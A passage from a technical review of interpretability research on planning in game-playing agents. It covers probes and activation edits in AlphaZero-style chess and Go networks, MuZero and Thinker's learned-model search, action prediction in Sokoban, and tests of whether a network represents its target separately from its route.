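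In one position studied by Lin and colleagues, the network misses a mate in one. It gives 28.8% probability to the mating move and 35.8% to a pawn capture. Removing White's g2 pawn, which has nothing to do with the mate, raises the mating move to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects that pawn has almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues think the network overestimates the need for defence in this position. A program that looked one move ahead for checkmate would never make this mistake. BT4 finds nearly all mates in one, so this is an exception, but it shows that a threat to give mate is one of several influences on the move.

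The 22,500 puzzles can't distinguish between the two explanations of why a move is best, because the winning move is also the move that a strong search would have taught the network to play.

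## Concepts and predicted futures in AlphaZero-style chess and Go networks

Leela's training follows the recipe of AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained such a system for chess. Before each move in its training games, a tree search guided by the network runs 800 simulations, and the share of simulations that go to each move becomes the network's training target. If $\pi_m$ is that share for move $m$ and $p_m$ is the probability that the network gave the move, training reduces

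$$-\sum_m \pi_m \log p_m,$$

along with a term for predicting the result of the game.

Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search spends 600 of its 800 simulations on it because it leads to mate several moves later. Training then pushes the probability towards 75%, but this target doesn't include the moves that lead to mate. After training on many similar positions, the network may play such sacrifices immediately without calculating the mate.

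McGrath and colleagues point out that this target also indirectly pushes the network to predict the consequences of its moves. A probe can decode later moves in Leela, and such predictions would explain this better than copying the target would, because the target for a position doesn't include those moves.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Most probing of AlphaZero-style networks is about the current position. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

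The positions came from 100,000 human games. For every concept, the researchers trained linear probes on each layer of the network at many points during training. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and a penalty on the weights made the probes rely on only a small part of them. The labels depend only on the position, so they stay the same throughout training. This avoids a problem with the Sokoban probes, whose scores can rise just because the agent's play becomes more regular, but it also means these probes can't show what AlphaZero will do.

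Many concepts were easier to decode from the network's layers than from its input. Stockfish's overall score for a position was very hard to decode at first and became easier after about 16,000 training steps. By step 64,000, a probe on the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the score's variation. Many other concepts began to emerge around step 32,000 of the million-step training run. A second run gave similar results.

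Only a few of the concepts refer to the future. The clearest example is whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. Probes for this concept became more accurate from layer to layer, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that lookahead of at least one move happens in the network itself, not only in the search.

The arrows in Sokoban predict what the agent will do, whereas a mate threat describes what the opponent could do if the player ignored it. A good player usually prevents the mate, so a probe trained on what happened next would mostly learn that no mate follows. Representing the threat is useful because it lets the network avoid the mate. However, as with Leela, learned patterns could also account for much of this, and the researchers did not edit the concept to see whether the network uses it.

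McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search looks further ahead during exchanges. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture.

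The group also decomposed the activations without labels. In the first layer, one component marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and later layers extended these moves. A component in the third layer counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. These components show which moves are possible, but they don't link moves into a sequence.

### Concepts from chosen and rejected lines

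Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that explain why AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another. They define a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that serves one or more concepts. This definition includes a purpose, unlike those used for Sokoban. The final aim is always the result of the game, but they expect plans to have intermediate aims too, such as winning a particular piece or controlling more of the board. These intermediate aims are subgoals in the sense used here.

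Their method starts from AlphaZero's search tree. It takes the line that the search chose and a line that the search rated clearly worse, and runs the network on each position in both. Let $z_t^+$ be a layer's activations at step $t$ of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ those at the same step of the rejected one. The concept is the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t \le T.$$

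The optimisation minimises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours vectors with few nonzero entries. A vector of zeros solves the problem as stated, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher than the rejected one by some margin. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. The lines are 5 or 10 moves deep, counting both sides, and the researchers add further rejected lines that branch off later.

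The network processes each position only after the search has made the moves leading to it. The vector therefore describes something that positions on the chosen line have in common, and does not show that the network represented those positions at the start. Testing that would require predicting which way the line goes from the activations at the first position alone.

The method also assumes that the search chose the line because of the concept, but the search follows the network's move probabilities and its estimates of the result. A vector that tracked only the estimated result could separate many of the pairs, since the researchers picked the rejected lines partly for their lower estimates.

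Two filters make this less likely. The researchers first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate a concept and checked whether it then chose the final version's moves more often in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left about 1.7% of the original concepts. Training on a concept's own examples helped the weaker version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the surviving vectors seem to capture something more specific than good play.

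Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the lines | Correct afterwards |
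|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The puzzles before and after were different and may not have been equally hard. No comparison group studied unrelated lines, so the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts.

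One puzzle illustrates the kind of plan these lines contain. The natural move for White's bishop is to e3, but AlphaZero first moves it to g5, inviting Black to attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, and would be lost if the pawn's advance hadn't weakened the position of Black's king. The reason for the bishop's detour therefore appears only several moves later. But the search worked out this line, and the puzzle doesn't show how much of it the network had represented.

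In Schut and colleagues' study, the clearest evidence about AlphaZero's objective comes from its moves, which can be observed without a probe. In one endgame, AlphaZero forces a draw. A grandmaster objected that Black could have played on without risk and waited for a mistake. Schut and colleagues explain that AlphaZero plays as if its opponent were equally strong, and that its objective doesn't favor one drawing move over another. Its training also doesn't penalize long games, so it sometimes chooses slow wins. These choices differ from those of a person who simply wants to win.

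### Ladders in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones, removing it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps the other's group one move from capture until the group reaches the edge.

Suppose White has a stone on C3 and Black has stones on B3, C2 and D2, with rows numbered from the top. Black plays C4, which leaves White only one neighbouring empty point, D3. The game can continue as follows:

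| | Black | White's only way to extend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C4 | D3 |
| 2 | E3 | D4 |
| 3 | D5 | E4 |
| 4 | F4 | E5 |

Each extension gives White two empty points, and Black immediately fills one of them. The group advances one point diagonally every four moves. On a 19 by 19 board, a ladder that starts here takes about 60 moves to reach the opposite corner, where White runs out of room and loses the whole group. If White has a stone in the right place along the way, the group connects to it and escapes, and Black is left with many weak stones. Whether C4 is a good move can therefore depend on a single stone 15 points away.

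Ladders are a good test of reading ahead because both players' moves are nearly forced, so the distance to the decisive event is known exactly, and because researchers can change the outcome by moving one distant stone. Decoding the staircase of moves would be weak evidence of reading ahead, since a simple rule generates it. Decoding whether the ladder works would be more informative, though a network might just check whether the diagonal is clear, as a person can do at a glance. Stones slightly off the path would make this shortcut less reliable, since some break the ladder and others don't.

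A program can play Go well and still misread ladders. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, often mishandled them, although beginners learn the pattern. Tree search doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the search described in Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), each simulation adds one position to the tree, so following a ladder for 60 moves takes at least 60 simulations down the same line. Until then, the search depends on the network's estimate of an unfinished ladder.

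### When the future is a training target

Wu's program, KataGo, surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. Part of the gain came from training the network to predict more than the best move and the winner. Additional outputs predict the opponent's reply and which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game.

For a board $b$ points wide, the ownership term in training is

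$$-\frac{1.5}{b^2} \sum_{l}\sum_{p} o(l,p)\,\log \hat o(l,p),$$

where $o(l,p)$ is 1 if player $p$ ends up owning point $l$, 0 if the other player does and 0.5 if they share it, and $\hat o$ is the network's prediction. Averaged over the board, ownership has a weight of 1.5, the same as the prediction of the winner. Wu's explanation for why this helps is that a lost game doesn't tell the network which part of the board it misjudged, while the ownership map does.

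A probe could decode the opponent's next move, or who will own a corner 150 moves later, from KataGo's activations simply because training rewarded the network for predicting both. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) states that KataGo doesn't use either output to play and that they only speed up training.

The network learns its ownership map by predicting how games end, whether or not the result is good for the player. If the opponent is going to take the corner, an accurate map shows the corner as the opponent's. The map resembles a represented objective because it describes the end state point by point, and in Go the player who owns more points wins, once the second player's compensation is added. But an objective would have to influence which of several possible endings the agent's moves bring about.

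The network may still use this information to choose moves, because the ownership and move outputs share most of their layers. One could test this by editing the activations so that a safe group appears lost, then checking whether the network starts to defend the group or gives it up. One could also probe a network trained without the additional outputs, which Wu trained to measure their benefit. If a probe found the opponent's reply equally well in that network, the training target couldn't be the reason the probe succeeds.

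The Sokoban arrows don't have this problem, because the DRC is trained to achieve good outcomes, not to predict its later moves. The problem does apply to its value estimate, because the DRC is trained to predict future reward. Wu suggests that agents in single-player settings could also learn to predict their own future actions. This might speed up learning, but it would make a decoded plan much harder to interpret.

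In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) take their labels for Go from people's written comments on games. These comments record what someone thought worth mentioning about a position, which may include a threat or a likely continuation, but not what the network will play. There seems to be no Go study yet like those on Sokoban and Leela, in which researchers decoded several moves of a plan, though informal work may exist. KataGo would be an awkward network to start with because of its training targets and because its inputs include features computed by Go-specific code. If one of those features showed whether a ladder works, the network could get the answer without looking ahead.

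## Agents that plan with an explicit model

MuZero and Thinker try out moves in a model before each real move. Unlike AlphaZero, they learn this model. They keep the sequences they try as lists of actions, so researchers can read a plan without a probe and compare it with what the agent does next.

### MuZero's search

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide MuZero into three networks. The representation network $h$ turns the observations so far into an array of numbers, the latent state. The dynamics network $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action, and outputs the next latent state and the reward it expects. The prediction network $f$ takes a latent state and outputs a policy and a value. For imagined actions $a^1, a^2, \dots$ this gives

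$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

During training, the program runs the model along five steps of recorded actions from a game. It adjusts all three networks together so that the predicted rewards, values and policies match the recorded rewards, the later results and the moves that the search preferred. This training does not require the latent state to resemble the board.

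A search consists of many simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score, until it reaches a state that is not yet in the search tree. The score of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average return of earlier simulations that took this action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P$ is the policy's probability for the action, $N$ counts the earlier simulations, and $c$ is about 1.25. Suppose nine simulations have passed through a position with three possible moves:

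| Move | Policy probability | Simulations so far | Average return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.70 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Up | 0.20 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Left | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

The next simulation tries "up". If the policy had given "up" only 2% and "right" 88%, the scores would be 0.64 and 0.87, and the search would continue with "right" despite its lower average return. The policy therefore strongly influences which plans the search examines.

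At the end of each simulation, MuZero adds the predicted rewards along the path to the value of the last state, and updates the average value of each move on the path. It chooses its real move according to how many simulations went through each candidate move, then searches again from the next position.

### Thinker's learned search

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) replaced this fixed procedure with one that the agent learns. Before every real move, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps. At each step, it picks an action to try in the model and decides whether to return to the current position and start a new line. A line can be at most five moves long. Only real moves earn reward, so the agent has to learn by trial and error how to use the model, and could learn to ignore it.

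The agent receives a summary of what it has imagined, so it doesn't have to remember everything. The summary has fewer than 100 numbers and includes the average and best return found for each move and how often the agent has tried that move. The agent also receives the model's latent state for the position it is imagining.

In Sokoban, Thinker solved 95% of levels after 50 million steps, compared with 93% in the published results for the DRC and 57% for the same learning algorithm without the model. Nine imaginary steps worked as well as 19, but each real move still requires much more computation than in an ordinary agent. The trained agent solved fewer levels when it had fewer imaginary steps than in training, which parallels the DRC's gain from thinking steps.

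In one example, Thinker imagines four lines of play that push different boxes towards targets, then follows the third for its next five moves. It also learned to start a new line when it reached a position it couldn't undo, whereas Monte Carlo tree search starts again whenever it reaches a new state. Chung and colleagues conclude that Thinker plans differently from the standard planning algorithms.

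### Predicting the next five moves

An explicit plan helps predict an agent's actions only if the agent follows it. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this by training four kinds of agent on Sokoban for 25 million steps each. They then trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast what each agent would do.

| Agent | How it chooses a move | What the predictor receives from inside the agent |
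|---|---|---|
| MuZero | tree search with a learned model | the imagined line that the search visited most |
| Thinker | learned search with a learned model | all imagined lines and their summaries |
| DRC(3,3) | recurrent network without a model | the hidden state at every tick |
| IMPALA | convolutional network without a model or memory | the last convolutional layer |

The study classes the DRC as an implicit planner and IMPALA as a non-planner. The predictor was trained on up to 50,000 moves and tested on 10,000 others. A baseline predictor received only the current board and action. Both predictors were convolutional networks followed by a three-layer transformer, so the baseline is much stronger than a linear probe on the raw board.

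In the first test, the predictor had to get all of the agent's next five actions right for its answer to count as correct. Access to MuZero's plan raised the predictor's accuracy from 40% to 87%. If the five predictions were independent and equally hard, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans gave a similar gain.

MuZero's imagined line already contains the five actions, so the predictor mostly has to copy them, which makes the size of the gain less surprising. The 87% therefore largely measures how often MuZero sticks to its plan, which it could abandon at any move because it searches again each time.

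The activations of the DRC and IMPALA gave only a moderate improvement over the baseline. Chung and colleagues suggest that this could be because the activations contain plans, or because they just describe the position in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw board. They don't decide between these explanations, since that would require interpreting the networks.

IMPALA's gain seems to favour the second explanation, because if a non-planner's activations help, the same kind of useful features could account for the DRC's gain. But IMPALA may be misclassified as a non-planner. The agent here is a deep convolutional network, and the two Sokoban groups decoded future box pushes from networks of that type. The DRC's gain could also come from a real plan, because the DRC followed edited arrows in the experiments described earlier.

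The test also suits MuZero and Thinker better than the DRC, because the predictor must output a timed list of actions, which is how MuZero and Thinker store their plans. For the DRC, the predictor would have to work out the order of the moves from a map of arrows, after compressing each tick's hidden state into 128 numbers. A modest gain is therefore weak evidence that the DRC has less of a plan. The agents were also trained for only 25 million steps, a tenth of the training that Bush and colleagues gave their DRC.

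### The blue square

In the second test, the researchers painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The colour had no effect on the game or the reward. Imagined lines again helped the predictor for MuZero and Thinker, but activations did not help it for the DRC and IMPALA.

Chung and colleagues suggest that the DRC and IMPALA ignore the blue square because it doesn't affect their reward. In a further test, including IMPALA's earlier layers, which may still represent the colour, improved the predictions a little. This slightly supports their explanation. But the predictor also sees the board, including the blue square. If it could read the agent's route from the activations, it could check whether the route crosses that square, even if the agent had ignored the colour. Either the route was too hard to extract in this form,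 or the activations added little to what the predictor could work out from the board.

The explicit planners' success also depended on a design choice. The MuZero in this comparison used the same type of model as Thinker, with an added loss term for predicting the board image. Its imagined lines of play therefore included images showing the blue square. An ordinary MuZero doesn't produce such images, so the result is little evidence of how well one could predict events from its latent states.

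### Simulating the agent

To predict the DRC and IMPALA without looking inside them, Chung and colleagues trained a separate model of Sokoban, let each agent play five moves in it, and gave the result to the predictor. The predictions for both agents were better than those made for MuZero and Thinker from their plans. The agents always took their most probable action and the model was almost perfect, so the simulated moves nearly matched the real ones.

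The researchers then made the model worse by reducing its size, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the agent up to one square from its true position. In the small model, an imagined box could pass through a wall. Predictions of actions generally suffered less when based on the plans of MuZero and Thinker than when based on simulations of the other agents. An agent in a faulty simulation sees boards it has never encountered and may behave oddly, whereas a plan made with a faulty model is still the plan the agent intends to follow. Results for the blue square were mixed. Each setting had only one trained agent of each kind, so small differences may not replicate.

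With a good model, then, IMPALA's next five moves were highly predictable although the predictor had no access to its activations.

### What the latent states contain

The actions in a MuZero plan are easy to read, but the latent states between them are not. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained MuZero on MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, in *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021). The car's true state is two numbers, position and speed, while the model's latent state had four, few enough to plot after a projection to three dimensions.

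The plots show that MuZero had largely recovered the two-dimensional space of positions and speeds, although it had never been trained to reconstruct them. It had distorted this space so that states with similar values lay close together. In the original space, a good state and a bad one are often neighbours even if the car needs a long detour to get from one to the other, but they are far apart in the latent space.

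The researchers also traced a successful run through the latent space in two ways, by encoding every real observation with $h$ and by encoding only the first one and letting $g$ predict the rest. The two paths should represent the same run, but they went through completely different regions of the space. Agents that saw the true state only once every ten steps still solved the task. One variant, trained with an extra term that pulls the two paths together, solved it without a new observation for up to 200 steps, though in a single run.

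A probe trained on the model's encoded observations could fail on its predicted states even though they contain the same information, because the model stores it somewhere else. Researchers would need to train, or at least test, the probe on predicted states at every depth.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, turned latent states back into pictures for 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins) and three Atari games. They used a decoder network trained together with the agent, which, unlike a probe, also pushed the latent states to contain the board. These agents played about as well as agents without a decoder, but an ordinary MuZero might not keep the board in its latent states.

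They compared decoded and true pictures after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 predicted steps. The results were as follows:

| Game | Encoded from the real observation | After a few predicted steps | After 20 predicted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | accurate | mostly accurate | blurry |
| Gomoku | some blurry, misplaced stones | mostly accurate | blurry |
| Atari games | outlines right, small moving objects blurred or missing | more mistakes | many mistakes |

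In Breakout, the decoder couldn't find the ball even when the model predicted no steps ahead. When the model predicted a whole game from the opening position, the decoded boards in Go and Gomoku roughly followed the real game, but the decoded Atari frames did not. The decoded boards were also less accurate for positions typical of early training, which the final agent rarely meets.

The pictures give only a lower limit on what the latent states contain, so the states may still contain the information after the pictures blur at 20 steps. Training covered only five predicted steps, so the decoder never learned to read states further ahead, and the model may store them differently there.

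Dreamer agents also have learned models, but these are trained to reconstruct observations, so decoding a picture from a Dreamer state mainly shows that this training worked. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) note in *What model does MuZero learn?* that Dreamer agents use imagined sequences only to train their policy. When such an agent acts, it has no explicit list of planned moves to check a probe against, so we have to ask whether it represents its future moves, just as we do for the DRC.

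### Good play with an inaccurate model

He et al. measured how well MuZero's model predicts the reward from a sequence of actions in Breakout and two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The predictions were nearly perfect over short sequences and got steadily worse over longer ones, even for actions the agent itself would choose. The errors were larger for actions the agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, a model from early in training was also poor at evaluating the better policy that the same agent learned later.

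They then removed the policy's influence on the search, so the search started out treating all actions alike. For this experiment, they replaced the value network with random play inside the model. This search worked with the true rules of the game, but with the learned model it was much weaker in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy guided the search again, the search stayed closer to actions that the model could predict, and the model's errors were smaller.

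He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model may help mainly by letting the agent represent values and policies better, much as the repeated layers of a model-free planner do. That would make MuZero more like the DRC. However, their experiments don't cover the games in which MuZero's search is most impressive. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched a search with a perfect model even when both had 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari games, longer searches brought little improvement, and MuZero played well even without searching, when it picked moves directly from its policy.

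Guei and colleagues explain part of this by averaging. In Go, the value of a single predicted state may be too high or too low, but these errors partly cancel when the search averages many states. In Pong, averaging didn't reduce the errors, but they stayed within a limited range and the agent still played well. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance dropped when the search grew to thousands of simulations.

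### Where the objective sits

MuZero's designers decided where it evaluates plans, whereas researchers had to look for any sign that the DRC evaluates its routes. MuZero's model outputs rewards and values, the search adds them up, and plans with higher totals get more simulations. MuZero therefore comes close to meeting Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer.

The objective is represented as a number, though, and a number can rank plans without saying what they lead to. Suppose an agent in Sokoban compares two imagined lines of three moves, with the rewards used by Guez and colleagues and a discount of 0.97 per step:

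| Imagined line | Predicted rewards | Value of the last state | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places a box on the third move, corridor stays open | −0.01, −0.01, 0.99 | 8 | 8.21 |
| Places a box on the second move, corridor blocked | −0.01, 0.99, −0.01 | 0.5 | 1.40 |

The first line scores highest, and 7.30 of its 8.21 points come from the value of its last state. The line ends after three moves, but that value reflects the completion of the level many moves later. Thinker's lines are never longer than five moves, while a typical training level takes about 30. For most of a level, the written plan therefore ends before reaching the finished board, which may be represented only by a number.

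The latent state at the end of a line could still contain the finished board, or where each box is going. MuZero's training doesn't require this, because a state that records only roughly how many boxes remain and how long they will take could be enough to predict the value. In Gomoku, Guei and colleagues found that the search sometimes continues after one player has won, because the model doesn't detect the end of the game. The decoded boards for these impossible positions become blurry, but the predicted result stays accurate for about ten more steps. The latent state can therefore encode who won without clearly encoding the winning position.

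The policy can encode preferences as well as the value function. It determines which lines the search explores, and in many Atari games it can play well without the search. If the policy gave a good plan low probability and the model mispredicted its outcome, the search might never find that plan, even with a value function that accurately represented winning.

The objective and the plan are even more loosely connected in Thinker. The agent sees the returns of its imagined lines in the summary, but it does not have to take the line with the highest return. Chung and colleagues argue that the objectives of planning and acting align because the same real reward trains both. Sharing a reward removes one possible conflict, but the reward can still leave the objective ambiguous, as in the mazes with red doors.

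MuZero would at least make this ambiguity easier to investigate. One could show the trained agent a maze with a blue door and a red object, and compare the values it assigns to standing next to each. These values would still need careful interpretation, because each depends on how good an outcome is, how soon the agent expects to reach it, and how likely it expects success to be. With a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.97, a value of 7.4 could mean certain success in ten steps or an 83% chance of success in four.

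## Whether the plan contains a target separate from the route

MuZero computes its imagined moves separately from the values that rank them, so researchers can study each on its own. The DRC's architecture does not build in this separation. Probes find arrows that lead from a box to a target, but the arrows would look the same whether the network built the route to reach that target or just extended it until it met one.

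A target would be separate from the route if the network drew a route to the new square when researchers changed the target, and drew another route to the original square when they destroyed the first one.

Cognitive scientists ask a similar question about goals in people and animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) identifies two properties behind most formal accounts, but doesn't offer them as a definition. Goals control rational behaviour, and they combine with other goals and with knowledge about the world. The second property separates a goal from a habit. In a typical experiment, a rat learns where to find water in a maze, and the experimenters then move the water. If a rat with little training stops running to the old place, the experimenters take this as evidence that it has a goal.

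### Seeing a target and heading for it

A network that represents the targets in Sokoban may only be perceiving them on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found a channel in the last layer of the FAR.AI network that marks the targets with an F1 score of 97.8%. Another channel is positive on boxes and targets that are not yet paired and negative on targets that already hold a box. Both channels represent what is on the board, and the maze map that Arghal and colleagues decoded from a language model is similarly limited, because it represents the surroundings without showing that the model prefers any place in them.

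The board doesn't show which box should go to which target, or in what order. There are 24 ways to pair four boxes with four targets, and on a hard level few of them may work. A pairing is a subgoal, and if the plan contains a target separate from the route, it is most likely a pairing.

The network's general tendency to connect boxes with targets lies in its weights, in the filters and kernels that start and extend paths the same way on every level. Training selected this tendency, so one could call it the network's objective. But a probe on activations can't find it, because it doesn't vary from level to level.

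This matters for choosing a test. If a researcher edited the target channels so that an empty floor square looked like a target, routes would probably extend backward from that square in any network that starts paths at targets, just as they would from a real target. The informative edit changes which target a particular box is meant for and leaves the target marks alone.

### What the three readings predict

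The table applies four tests to the first section's three readings of a decodable route. A "free" target has no box on it yet.

| Test | The board gives the route away | Look-ahead only | Represented end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the route's arrows, then stop | Play doesn't follow the edited arrows | Play follows them; the network then builds whichever route connects first | Play follows them; the network then builds a route to the original target |
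| Block the route with a wall | The arrows change to suit the new board | New route to whichever free target connects first | New route to the same target, even if another is somewhat easier to reach |
| Move the target on the board | The arrows lead to the new square | The arrows lead to the new square | The arrows lead to the new square, even if another free target is now nearer |
| Edit which target the box is for, leaving the arrows alone | No change in the intended direction | No change in the intended direction, since there is no such thing to edit | The network rebuilds the route to the new target |

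As described earlier, the Sokoban agents often follow edited arrows, so the first reading can't fully explain their networks. The other two readings differ only on what happens to the target, and most of the published experiments weren't designed to show that.

After Taufeeque and colleagues stopped their edits, the agent returned to a shorter route, which fits both columns. When Bush and colleagues blocked a route with a wall, the new route usually led to the same target, as in the last column. But with no spare target, keeping the same target was usually also the easiest repair.

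Neither group reports moving a target during a level, which would be the closest equivalent to moving the rat's water. The agent would probably pass this test, because the network receives the board again at every tick. Targets are also in different places on every level, so a habit of going to particular squares could not have solved the training levels. It would be more useful to measure whether a box keeps its target when another free target becomes nearer.

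### Probes for the next box and the next target

The experiment closest to the last row of the table is by Taufeeque and colleagues. They trained one probe to mark the square of the box that the agent will move next and another to mark the target that the agent will fill next. They then edited the activations to raise a probe's score at a different square and counted how often the agent acted accordingly.

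| Probe | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions, for comparison | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe's F1 score of 54.3% may not reflect any knowledge of the next target. A rule that marks every free target would have an F1 score of 57% if the agent spent equal time with four, three, two and one targets left. Over one board of each kind, it would mark ten squares, four of them correctly, which gives a precision of 40% and a recall of 100%. The rule would do worse on real data, because the agent may spend longer on the first boxes, and a lost level may have no next target at all. If four targets were always free, its F1 score would be 40%. The probe could learn this rule from the activations, since the network has a channel that marks unsolved boxes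 and targets. Taufeeque and colleagues report no baseline to compare the probe with.

The next-box probe is clearly more accurate, but the agent's position gives it an easy clue. Once the agent has started pushing a box, it stands right next to the box it will push next.

The edits succeeded so rarely that the successes may have been accidents. An agent disturbed by an edit will sometimes fill a different target by chance, and the results include no random vectors to show how often. As with the arrows, the best-case figures add no evidence beyond the averages. Three independent attempts at 4.6% each would succeed at least once in $1 - 0.954^3 = 13.2\%$ of situations, which matches the reported figure. The same calculation for the next box gives 15.6%, against a reported 15.1%.

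These weak effects have several possible explanations. The network may not represent the next target at all, or it may compute the target from the arrows and not use it to draw them. The edit may also have changed the wrong channels, because probes can put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. Editing the right channels directly might work better, as it did for agent moves. The arrows also still led to the old target after the edit, so the network had conflicting information, most of it in favour of the old plan.

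Even a successful edit would not have shown that the agent changed which box it planned to put on which target. The label records only which target the agent will fill next, so the agent could have followed the edit by filling the targets in a different order, with each box still going to the same target.

### Traces of targets in the channels

The path-channel paper's short notes on all 96 channels give a better idea of where the network might pair a route with its target. Several channels mix information about routes with information about where they end. One is active for rightward pushes that end on a target, and more strongly near the target. Another mostly marks upward pushes but sometimes also marks the next target. A third seems to show all possible paths that lead to targets. These are informal descriptions from inspecting the channels by eye, but they suggest that the network stores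 where a route ends in the same place as the route.

Target marks matter. According to the same notes, disabling one channel that responds to targets, boxes and the agent changed 18 of 20 levels. We would expect this of any network that starts its paths at targets, so the result doesn't help us choose between the last two columns of the table.

The disruption experiment described earlier is more informative. The network depended far more on what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves than on what the other 37 had stored. It can reread the targets' positions from the board at every move, but not a pairing, because the board doesn't show one. If it stored pairings in the other 37 channels and depended on them, disrupting those channels should have done more damage. The network might still recompute pairings quickly or need them only on some levels, so this is moderate evidence that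 any pairing is stored in the path channels, together with the arrows.

### Boxes that change targets

Bush and colleagues show five handmade levels in which the decoded routes of two boxes lead to the same target at first, and then one route changes. In the level described earlier, the box that could reach only the shared target kept it, and the other box got a new target. The same happened in a second level, at the fourth tick.

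This result has a simpler possible explanation than the network assigning the contested target to the box that needed it more. The network also extends paths backward from the targets, and a path from an unused target can reach only a box that has a way to get there. The box with one option never receives a rival route, so only the other box's route can change. A third level seems to work like this. The lower-left box's route first ran towards the lower right, where it conflicted with another box. The network had meanwhile built a path connecting the lower-left box to the top-left target, and the box's route switched to that path.

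Something must still make the network abandon the established route. Competition between arrows on one square may not be enough, because two routes to the same target needn't cross anywhere else. Bush and colleagues infer that the network has learned that a box fills its target. If so, it knows something about targets beyond the arrows, but this knowledge could be a general rule that weakens any route to a target that another route has already reached. The network could apply such a rule without recording which box the target is for.

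The level in which the FAR.AI agent keeps swapping two boxes on the same target also suggests that its pairings of boxes and targets are not stable. A network that had assigned the two boxes to different targets and kept to that assignment would not keep swapping them. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a 1973 problem in which a planner that completes one subgoal at a time has to undo the first to achieve the second. They report that such cases are rare and that the network usually resolves conflicts between boxes.

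Abel and Ho give an example of the problem the network faces in these levels. One goal for a rat is to reach a large cheese and a small blue one, and another is to reach the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the best paths for the two goals takes the rat straight to the large cheese without reaching either small one. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then find a path. Similarly, combining the shortest routes for four boxes rarely solves the level. The decoded plans that resolve conflicts are evidence that the network combines subgoals to some extent, but the level with two boxes on one target shows that it doesn't always succeed.

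### A value for each plan

A network could also represent an objective as a score. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such a score in 2024, using the value probes described earlier. The probes predicted the network's value estimate well from the whole board and less well from single squares, but provided no evidence of separate values for different plans.

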